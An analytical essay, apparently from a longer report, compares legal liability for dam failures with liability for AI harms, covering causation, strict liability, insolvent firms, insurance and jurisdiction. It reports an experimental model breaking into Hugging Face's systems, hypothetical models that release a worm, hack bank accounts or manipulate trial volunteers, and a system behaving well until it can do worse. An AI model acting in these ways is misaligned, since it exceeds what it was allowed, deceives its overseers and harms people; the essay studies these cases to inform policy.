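People can generally sue a government only if it has agreed to let them. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the United States has agreed to be sued for many kinds of negligence, but another federal statute protects it from liability for flood damage related to flood control projects. When the Bureau of Reclamation's Teton Dam failed in June 1976, the victims could not be sure of winning anything in court.

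Congress passed *Public Law 94-400* (1976) three months after the Teton Dam failed. The law committed the government to compensate people fully for deaths, injuries and lost property "without regard to the proximate cause", so victims didn't have to show that anyone had been careless. Payments covered only financial losses, according to a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The government had paid $322 million by the time the programme ended in 1987, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Teton Dam Failure Site, Idaho*.

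The act excluded insurance companies seeking to recover what they had paid policyholders. They instead sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act for more than $7 million, and the government invoked the flood control immunity, according to Judge Schroeder's opinion in *Aetna Insurance Company v. United States* (OpenJurist).

Even at Teton, some deaths were hard to attribute to the dam's failure. The Bureau of Reclamation's history of the project lists eleven deaths. Six people drowned, two had heart attacks, a 94-year-old woman died in hospital after her evacuation, a man died when his gun went off as he took it out of his vehicle, and a woman killed herself. A court might have held the dam's owner responsible for all eleven deaths or for only the six drownings.

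People harmed by the Teton Dam failure were compensated better than most dam-failure victims, but taxpayers paid for it. The payments therefore gave the Bureau of Reclamation's engineers little personal reason to be more careful.

### Buffalo Creek and Ka Loko

The Pittston Company, which could afford to pay damages, owned the coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek through a subsidiary. Most survivors of the 1972 flood settled with Pittston directly. Another 643 people sued for $64 million, nearly all claiming for severe emotional distress as well as other losses. Pittston objected that 33 of them had not been in the valley that day. The judge let those 33 claims go forward, partly because the survivors accused the company of recklessness, which is worse than ordinary negligence.

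The case settled for $13.5 million, or about $21,000 for each plaintiff before legal fees. Roughly $6 million of this was for psychological harm, and Binder reports that each survivor received between $7,500 and $10,000 after fees and expenses. The case helped establish that disaster survivors could claim for emotional distress. Because it settled, no court decided whether Pittston was liable for its subsidiary's dam.

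Criminal law can punish a dam owner personally, even one with no money. After Ka Loko Dam failed in 2006, Hawaii prosecutors charged its owner, James Pflueger, with manslaughter. They alleged that he had filled in the spillway, which he denied. In 2013 he pleaded no contest to the lesser charge of reckless endangering, and his company pleaded no contest to seven counts of manslaughter. A judge sentenced him to seven months in jail in 2014.

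Prosecutions over the Brumadinho dam collapse have been slow. Prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof than people suing for compensation, which is hard because several owners, engineers and officials have usually shaped a dam's condition over decades. Criminal charges are therefore most useful against an owner who did something obviously dangerous, and much less useful against one who put off an expensive repair.

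### Whether liability changed owners' conduct

Nobody seems to have measured whether dam owners take better care where liability is stricter. A comparison would be difficult because the records of early failures are poor and can't show which dams would have failed if their owners hadn't been liable.

The cases that reached court are discouraging. In one from Pennsylvania, decided in 1950, state officials had told a company that its dam was unsafe and would probably fail in a flood. The company's officers promised to fix it, did nothing, and lost the lawsuit after the dam failed. Boyce Hydro had even more warning at Edenville. These examples are a biased sample, though, because an owner who repairs a dam after a warning doesn't end up in court.

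The dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, is a fairer test of whether strict liability deters dam owners, because it was built after the law had changed. According to Shugerman, the state's courts had been applying strict liability to hazardous industries since 1891. The Bayless company still skimped on the foundation and kept using the dam after part of it had slid. Strict liability didn't stop the company's owner from taking an enormous risk to save money, though one company is weak evidence, and he may never have heard of the courts' rulings.

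Liability probably has more effect on owners who have lawyers, engineers and something to lose. Binder advises owners to check their dams often, keep records of every repair, and test their evacuation plans, and a company that follows this advice to avoid a lawsuit will also have a safer dam. An owner might be tempted to avoid inspections, since a report of a fault is evidence that the owner knew about it. The law reduces that temptation by holding owners liable for faults they should have discovered, including those that existed when they bought the dam.

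Liability also deters too little if victims recover only part of their losses. The Buffalo Creek plaintiffs settled for about a fifth of what they had asked for, though plaintiffs often ask for more than they have lost, so the true shortfall may have been smaller. If the owner of the imaginary dam expected to pay only a fifth of the $120 million, the bigger spillway would be worth about $3.1 million to the owner, less than the $6 million it would cost. Edenville's owner went bankrupt, and an owner who expected to do the same would have even less reason to build the spillway.

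## AI harms that are spread out or hard to trace to a cause

After a dam fails, victims may have to prove that the owner was careless, but they rarely have to prove which dam the water came from. Premise 3 assumes that people harmed by AI can likewise trace an injury to a particular model. Critics often reply that AI harms are diffuse, but that word covers at least four problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

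### Four meanings of diffuse harm

Some AI harms cost many people a little each. If a chatbot gives 500,000 people wrong tax advice that costs them $40 each, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $40. A class action, which combines many people's claims into one case, can solve this problem, and so can a lawsuit by a state. US negligence law creates another obstacle because it requires people to take care against causing purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

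In other cases the loss is large but nobody can prove what caused it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. A chatbot conversation leaves a better record, but even a complete transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

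Harm can also depend on another person's choice, as when someone uses a model to plan a shooting. Even if everyone agrees that the model helped, they may dispute whether its developer should be held responsible for what the user decided to do.

Some AI harms may have no identifiable victim. Thousands of false news stories written by AI might mislead voters, but no single voter has an injury that a court could put a price on. Tort law, which includes negligence and strict liability, mostly deals with injured people and damaged property.

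These problems can occur together. If criminals use AI to swindle a million people out of $40 each and are never caught, each victim's loss is small, nobody knows which model they used, and the criminals, rather than the developer, chose to commit the crime.

### AI disasters as plain as a flood

A flood from a failed dam has an obvious source, a path that engineers can map in advance, and victims who mostly live within a few miles. Some harms are still hard to attribute, such as the heart attacks during the Teton flood, but they are a small share of the total.

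Some AI disasters would be as easy to trace as a dam failure. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In another of their examples, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.

In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in a breach that lasted for days. Fifteen states then demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Hugging Face would not need statistics to show whose model caused the breach.

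Frontier AI laws are mainly concerned with large single incidents, so diffuse harm is a less serious problem for them than critics might suppose. Victims can trace the cause of such an incident about as well as they can after a flood. But one danger these laws address is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Unless the police caught the attacker and recovered the conversations with the model, the victims might know what had made them ill but not which model had helped.

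### A 23% chance of being a victim

Suppose 100 people a year would suffer a certain illness anyway, and an AI system adds 30 cases. Doctors can't tell the two groups apart. For any one of the 130 patients, the chance that the system caused the illness is

30 / (100 + 30) ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a chance above 50%. All 130 claims therefore fail, although the system certainly harmed 30 people.

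More generally, if there are B background cases and the system adds A, the chance that the system caused any given patient's case is A / (A + B). This exceeds one half only if A exceeds B, so the developer pays nothing unless its system more than doubles the number of cases. The rule especially benefits a developer whose product worsens a common problem. With a background of 10,000 cases, a system could add 9,999 and no patient would recover damages.

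The rule can also make a developer pay too much. The table assumes damages of $1 million per illness and a background of 100 cases.

| Cases the system adds | Harm it causes | Total paid under the more-likely-than-not rule | Total paid if damages match each patient's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| 110 | $110 million | $210 million | $110 million |

The calculation treats the patients as identical, but they often won't be. Suppose 40 of the 130 had discussed the relevant subject with the system, and all 30 extra cases are among them. The chance that the system caused the harm is then 75% for each of those 40, so only they can recover damages. Developers of hosted models have the records to sort users in this way. Those records may make AI harm easier to trace than harm from air pollution, since nobody keeps a record of what each person breathed.

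### Paying for a share of the harm

Under proportional liability, shown in the last column of the table, the defendant pays each victim in proportion to the chance that it caused the injury. Each of the 130 patients would receive about $231,000. In total, the developer would pay for the harm it had done, which is the right amount to make it careful.

The compensation is much less accurate. The 30 people whom the system harmed get less than a quarter of what they lost, and the other 100 get money from a company that did nothing to them. A court also needs to know the number of extra cases. If experts could say only that the background was between 80 and 120 cases, the developer could owe anywhere from $10 million to $50 million. At $100,000 a claim, legal costs would add up to $13 million to distribute $30 million, though a class action would be cheaper. Courts would probably also want a minimum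 probability, since otherwise anyone with a 1% chance of being a victim could sue for 1% of their losses.

Developers could help measure how much harm their models cause. They often release a model to some users before others, so researchers could compare the two groups. The comparison would be quite reliable if the developer chose the early users at random. But a company facing lawsuits has little reason to run that study. Ramakrishnan thinks one of the worst features of tort law is that it discourages companies from producing evidence about whether their products cause harm.

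Market-share liability deals with cases where victims know what kind of product injured them but not who made it. The best-known example concerns DES, a drug doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. Many companies had sold the same drug, and the daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed them to collect from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market.

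A scam victim might similarly know that an AI model wrote the messages but not which one. But DES was the same drug regardless of who made it, while AI models differ in their safeguards. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one blocks nearly all scams while the other blocks none. Under market-share liability, each pays half the damages, so the careful developer's safeguards don't reduce its share. A court could divide the damages by measured misuse instead of sales, but it would then rely on the developers' own reports of how often criminals used their models.

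### When courts accept weaker proof

Courts have other ways to help victims who can't prove a cause. If a company failed to warn people of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, because nobody can prove what the victim would have done. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell off a ship, and nobody discovered he was gone until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to turn back. The appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages, even though a search might well not have found the sailor alive.

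Ramakrishnan gives these examples to show that judges often relax the rules on causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. He considers asbestos the most important example in practice. People with cancer usually couldn't show which company's asbestos had caused it, and courts radically changed the standard of proof, though not always openly. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote more generally that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

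Victims of AI can't count on this leniency, because it depends partly on the judge and applies most readily to defendants who behaved badly. If the developer in the illness example had taken every reasonable precaution, each of the 130 patients could still show only a 23% chance that the AI caused their illness, and could not show that the developer was careless.

### Strict liability removes fault but not cause

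Strict liability wouldn't help those patients either. They wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its system made them ill.

Strict liability removes one difficult question about causation. Under negligence, a victim must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The victim has to show that the tests would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil, who proposes strict liability, argues that this may be difficult because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Under strict liability, the victim needs to show only that the model's advice caused the injury.

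Weil also argues that negligence law focuses on precautions. If no known precaution could have prevented the harm a model causes, its developer may escape liability even if releasing the model was too risky. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm anyway, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with both points. On causation, he says that courts have relaxed the rules before. On unpredictable behaviour, he says that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had defended a lawsuit by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.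 A jury would probably react badly to a company that said it had released a model without knowing what it might do.

His main objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so they shouldn't have to pay for all the harm. For example, a developer might have to decide how readily its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will be safer for knowing, but a few might use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer had to pay for every such injury, it would make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unreasonable.

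Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could take the money and still make its model refuse. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answer, and no government is likely to do that well. He is right, and his point applies to many ordinary uses of AI.

It applies much less to a model that hacks another company without being told to, because the developer has no useful service to withdraw. Strict liability therefore seems easier to justify for what a model does without instructions than for what people do with its help. Courts already tend in this direction, since they usually don't hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects once the objects have been sold, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

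The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a jury find a developer negligent from the model's behaviour alone, for example if it encouraged a child to commit suicide. The plaintiff wouldn't need an expert to explain what the developer should have done. Courts draw a similar inference when a dam gives way on a sunny day. He also wants courts to recognise a duty to avoid some financial and emotional injuries, such as those caused by an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. He is even open to strict liability for the most flagrant malfunctions. Dam law doesn't settle the argument, because American states are divided over whether a dam's owner must be at fault to be liable.

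### Leaked data as escaped water

Danielle Citron's *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007) applies the reservoir rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* to databases of sensitive personal information. It compares these databases with the reservoirs that powered textile mills, because both are harmless while contained but do great damage when they leak. Citron proposed making companies strictly liable for leaked data because technology was changing too fast for negligence law and she thought legislators were unlikely to act.

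Her comparison of stored data to stored water works well in one respect. A company chooses to collect the data, profits from it, and can guard it much better than the people it concerns. But stolen data is far harder to trace than water. Suppose a thief opens a credit card in someone's name after 12 companies have leaked that person's details. If each leak is equally likely to be the source, the chance that the details came from any one company is about 8%. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that a company's security was poor, but would still have to prove that its leak led to the fraud, which may be harder.

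Citron also argued that disasters such as the Johnstown flood helped persuade American courts to adopt the reservoir rule. That precedent is weaker than she supposed, because several states had accepted the rule before the flood.

### The lawsuits against AI companies

OpenAI faced around 80 injury claims and state lawsuits in October 2026, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The true number may be slightly lower, because the blog's list of states suing OpenAI includes Pennsylvania but links to a complaint about a different company, Character.AI.

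Many of these cases depend on what caused the harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family claims that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to kill himself. The complaint alleges that OpenAI launched the model, GPT-4o, early to beat Google by a day, and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI argues that it tested the model thoroughly and that the teenager was already mentally ill. Even if the family proves that the tests were rushed, it may still have to show that longer tests would have changed what the model told him.

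In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Epilepsy can be fatal on its own, so her death alone doesn't show that ChatGPT was responsible. But if the records show that she followed the schedule, they would be much stronger evidence of causation than a statistical comparison.

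Other suits concern harm that a user did to someone else. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. The company argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow suing over the same attack told the court that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

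The argument about the gunman's plans matters because courts tend to excuse a defendant if another person's crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models, which makes at least some misuse foreseeable. A developer whose safety framework discusses biological weapons would struggle to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable. Still, foreseeing misuse in general is different from knowing what a particular user intends. Some courts have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for entirely foreseeable shootings because they thought such lawsuits undesirable. However, a 2025 California law prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously.

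In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major chatbot case to produce a ruling. The judge treated the chatbot as a product, which makes product liability claims possible. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

Social media cases have gone further. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction in minors and awarded a combined $381 million, according to TNW (2026). TNW describes both as negligence verdicts, which would mean that jurors accepted a causal link between the platforms' design and harm to children who had many other influences in their lives. Jurors may accept a similar link for chatbots.

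### What the states are claiming

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise. The complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and validating delusions. They also mention bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

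According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which avoid several of the problems with diffuse harm. A state can add up small losses that no individual would sue over. It can generally win penalties for a misleading statement by proving that the company misled consumers, without proving that the statement injured a particular person. It can also ask for changes to the product. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

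Florida's suit, filed in June, adds claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, which is interference with the rights of the general public. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, even if nobody could prove which users were harmed.

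State lawsuits can produce large sums. According to Levy, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state about harm to children. But penalties for misleading consumers depend on what a company said about its product, so a developer that admitted its model was dangerous and released it anyway would be much harder to sue on this basis.

### Liability as a support for regulation

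Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should support regulation of frontier AI, and that regulation is the better choice if governments must pick one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that leave the law no clearer. A regulator can require precautions against election interference even though no voter could sue over it. Liability is still useful because courts can consider dangers that the rules overlooked, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

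Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion despite defending negligence liability. He thinks liability alone can have perverse effects, since a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence for the people suing it. For example, if a developer offers a model through its own service, its records may later show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the model instead, which is riskier, there may be no such records, making a lawsuit harder to win.

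Regulators could make these harms easier to trace by requiring developers to keep records of how people use their hosted models, and to let independent researchers compare users who received a new model early with those who had to wait. Victims would then have some of the evidence they need, much as inspection reports help people who sue a dam's owner. But users would lose some privacy, because the most useful records would be their conversations about their health, families and state of mind.

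## Operators who cannot pay, can move or have released copies

Victims who can prove that a model injured them may still recover nothing. Under Premise 3, courts can reach the developer and it can pay, but a developer may be as short of money as the Edenville dam's bankrupt owner, or have all its assets abroad. If it has published the model, it can't stop other people's copies from doing more harm. Dam owners are often short of money too, but they can't move a dam to another country or release copies of it.

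### Why a firm with little to lose takes too little care

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. This affects the firm's behaviour before any accident, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose.

Suppose a firm has assets of 10 and may cause harm of 100, both in millions of dollars. The chance of harm is 1% a year, and care costing 0.3 would cut it to 0.5%. Care then saves society

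(0.01 − 0.005) × 100 = 0.5

but saves the firm only

(0.01 − 0.005) × 10 = 0.05

Society would gain from the care, but the firm would spend 0.3 to save 0.05. The care would pay for itself only if the firm had assets of at least 60.

This calculation assumes strict liability. A negligence rule gives a firm a stronger reason to be careful, because a careful firm owes nothing for an accident. Taking care therefore avoids the whole expected payment, which is 1% of the firm's assets.

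| Firm's assets | Saved by care under strict liability | Saved by care under negligence | Does it spend 0.3 on care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Only under negligence |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |

The middle row is a problem for Weil's case for strict liability. But negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell what reasonable care is, and researchers are still studying which precautions work best for frontier AI.

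Judgment-proof firms also take up activities they should avoid. Even with care, this firm's activity costs society 0.8 a year (0.3 for the care and 0.5 in expected harm). If the activity earns 0.4, nobody should do it, but the firm will do it without care because it expects to pay only 0.1 in damages.

The largest AI developers are wealthy. Meta's $18 billion settlement with the states is 18 times the property damage that California and Illinois count as catastrophic. A company like that could pay far more in damages than most private dam owners. Weil is concerned with larger disasters. If damages were $10 million for each death, a model that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, more than any developer could pay. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

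Smaller developers reach that point much sooner, and those with revenue below $500 million are also exempt from the heaviest duties in the state laws. On Shavell's argument, the case for regulating these companies is the strongest because liability deters them least.

### Making operators buy insurance

A firm like the one in the example won't buy full insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it could never pay. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium for the full 100 would be 1 a year for a careless firm and 0.5 for a careful one. Spending 0.3 on care would then cut the firm's premium by 0.5, so it would take care.

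Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. Otherwise both pay the same premium, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may then be better to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This requirement keeps out the firms with the least to lose without weakening the incentives of the rest, but it also keeps out some firms whose work is worth the risk. In AI, it would favour the largest companies.

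Few countries seem to require insurance for dams. A law that Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, passed in 2000, *On the Safety of Hydrotechnical Structures of Hydroelectric Power Plants*, requires owners of hydropower dams to have liability insurance if an accident would threaten lives or do more than insignificant damage to property or the environment. The government sets the amount of cover. An owner without insurance may not operate the plant, and officials can order the dam out of service even while the owner appeals. Russia has a similar requirement for hazardous facilities, including dams. NRCS, a conservation agency in the US Department of Agriculture, merely advises owners in *Dam Safety Resources for Dam Owners* that they need liability insurance.

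A rule like Latvia's depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover, and they are mostly unwilling to do so for dams that hold mine waste. Becker (2020), writing as a head of mining at the insurer Munich Re, explains in *Insurability of Tailings Related Risk* that many of these dams are at least thirty years old and that their condition is almost impossible to establish.

Insurers that did cover tailings dams were slow to check their safety. According to Becker, they began offering lump-sum cover about 15 years earlier, without examining each dam in detail, and competition between them then raised the limits year after year. The cover was for property damage and lost business, so it did little for injured people downstream. By 2019, after the failures in Brazil, underwriters were asking for outside engineers' reports and refusing some owners who didn't supply them. Trout hopes insurers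 would press AI developers for safer designs before anything went wrong, but the experience with tailings dams suggests they might do so only after expensive losses.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single AI fault that produced thousands of claims at once. Thousands of businesses may be running a faulty model on the same day, whereas a dam can flood only one valley. Specialist insurers have started to sell some of the cover that others exclude, but mainly to businesses that use AI tools, which are a much smaller risk than frontier developers.

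### Sharing the cost of a disaster

If no insurer will cover a risk alone, several can share it. Becker proposes national or global pools for tailings dams, which mining companies, governments and international bodies could subsidise. A pool could appoint engineers to check that members met a common safety standard, and could also lend money for urgent clean-up. He concedes that mines that can't get ordinary insurance probably need the pool most. Letting those mines join would help their victims, but safer mines or taxpayers would have to subsidise the cover.

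Operators of American nuclear plants pool their liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Their liability is capped at that total unless Congress decides otherwise.

*Catastrophic Liability* recommends this model for AI. It suggests that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and that a cap on liability could encourage thorough documentation. An industry pool would also give each developer a reason to object to a competitor's carelessness, since it would have to help pay for the damage. But there are more than 90 American reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would have to promise more than $3 billion each to match the nuclear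 pool, and a disaster might bankrupt one or two of them just when the others needed their money.

The more serious problem is the cap. A developer that would never owe more than $16 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $16 billion one, even if it could pay more. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to be careful, just as a lack of money does in Shavell's example. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the cap limits the compensation but not the harm. Weil rejects the model for AI because he thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A pool could still be worth having to compensate victims, as long as nobody relied on it to make developers careful.

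### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil wants developers to pay before the uninsurable disaster happens. He proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. On top of ordinary damages for their injuries, the developer would owe punitive damages for the danger that a similar but more patient system might have behaved well until it could do something much worse.

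For this to work, warning shots have to be much more common than catastrophes. Let H be the harm from a catastrophe, N the number of warning shots for each catastrophe, and M the most that a court could collect in one case. Each warning shot should cost the developer H / N, and the court can collect that amount only if

H ≤ N × M

If at most $10 billion in damages can be collected for each warning shot, and there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a $10 trillion disaster. With only 10 warning shots, they can cover no more than $100 billion. Weil accepts that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

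To apply the formula, a court would also have to estimate how bad the catastrophe might have been and how often such incidents lead to one, and nobody has those numbers. American constitutional law is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be acceptable. If the drug trial's victims had injuries worth $5 million, that would suggest a limit of about $45 million, while Weil's formula might call for billions. Legislators could perhaps set a separate penalty by statute, but someone would still have to estimate the risk.

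Near misses also don't always have a victim who can sue. Part of the dam at Austin slid in January 1910, giving the company a clear warning 20 months before 78 people died, but a near miss like that may injure nobody. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face is better suited to a lawsuit, because another company was harmed and knows whose model did it. Even so, large punitive damages would give developers a strong reason to settle such cases quietly. Weil's proposal would work better alongside a duty to report incidents, so that a private settlement couldn't hide the warning from everyone else.

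### How governments reach a developer

A dam is subject to the law of the place where it stands, wherever its owner lives. An AI developer may have its headquarters in one country, train a model in a second and sell access to it in a hundred others. Any of these countries can try to apply its law to the developer.

| Route | Who is covered | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The market served | Developers that offer a model to people in the country | Models that developers use only internally abroad, and attacks from abroad |
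| The company's seat | Developers based in the country | Foreign developers, and companies that leave |
| The data centre | Anyone training or running a model there | Copies running elsewhere |

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on control of access to the EU market. It applies to a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even one with no office there. The EU's strongest threat is to exclude a developer from this large market, which matters less to a developer with few European customers. A fine may be hard to collect from a developer with no European assets.

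When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, it relied largely on the company being based in the United States. Anthropic complied the same day because it is an American company with a great deal to lose at home. The Commerce Department could not have expected the same result from sending that letter to a developer in Hangzhou.

Weil worries that strict liability in one country would drive developers to another. He thinks the risk is smaller than it looks because a developer that moved would still be liable for injuring people in the country it left, though a court there might not be able to collect damages. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

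So far there is better evidence that developers withhold products than that they relocate. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not give the EU its next Llama models that handled both images and text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law rather than the AI Act. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after an order from the Italian data protection authority. Neither company moved its headquarters. No frontier developer seems to have left California because of SB 53, although that law is light enough to give them little reason to leave.

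Developers have been more willing to move their computing. When American export rules stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, some companies used those chips in data centres outside China. A strict licensing law for training could also push computing abroad, because a company can rent a foreign data centre without moving its staff.

### From a Brazilian dam to an English court

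Dam law has dealt with foreign owners. On 5 November 2015 the Fundão tailings dam near Mariana, Brazil, collapsed, killing 19 people, destroying villages and polluting the Doce river. Samarco, a Brazilian company, owned the dam. The mining group BHP owned half of Samarco through a chain of subsidiaries, according to *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2025), an account by Serle Court, a barristers' chambers whose members acted for the victims. Vale, which also owned the dam at Brumadinho, owned the other half.

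The victims sued BHP's parent companies in England. The English courts had jurisdiction because BHP was domiciled there (Spears, 2022, *Mass environmental tort claim may be heard in the UK*). A judge struck out the claims in November 2020 as unmanageable, but the Court of Appeal revived them in 2022.

On 14 November 2025 the High Court held two BHP companies strictly liable as polluters. It also found that they were at fault and that the risk of collapse was foreseeable, the Law Gazette (2025) reported. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal, according to Serle Court's *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation* (2026). A damages trial based on 40 lead claimants is due to start in April 2027, more than 11 years after the collapse.

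The victims' lawyers have valued the claims at up to £36 billion, and the costs of the case already exceed £300 million, according to Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2026). The victims could afford the case only because investors paid for it in return for a share of the winnings. In September 2026 two of those investors were backing rival law firms for control of the case (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026, *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*). The English court blocked a change of lawyers in October (Caixeta, 2026, *Justiça inglesa mantém escritório em ação bilionária da tragédia de Mariana*). BHP complained that the dispute had disrupted preparations for the damages trial (Law360, *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*).

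More than 620,000 people and organisations had claims when the High Court ruled. By November 2026 the number was about 400,000, according to the law firm's chief executive, interviewed in *Ação em Londres* (Parreiras, 2026). Brazilian municipalities had withdrawn after a settlement in Brazil. BHP has long argued that Brazil is the best place for victims to seek compensation.

The Mariana case is encouraging for people harmed by a foreign AI developer, particularly one that works through a local subsidiary with little money, because the court found the parent companies liable. Buffalo Creek produced no such ruling, since Pittston settled before any court decided whether it was liable for its subsidiary's dam. Shavell lists making a parent company liable among the remedies for firms that cannot pay the damages they owe, because the parent has assets and can control what the subsidiary does.

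But the High Court was applying Brazilian law, which both sides agreed governed the claims. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* (2025) stresses that the judgment doesn't reflect English principles of liability. The next parent company to be sued in England may therefore win if the harm happened in a country with weaker law. The dam's fixed location also simplified the case, because the damage was in Brazil and one country's law covered it. If a model injured people in 40 countries, a court might have to apply 40 countries' laws. The victims could sue BHP in England only because it had a company there. A developer whose companies and assets were all in a country with unsympathetic courts would be much harder to sue.

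### Models that have been published, stolen or imitated

Copying a model takes hours, far less than the months it takes to move a company. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in a little over two hours.

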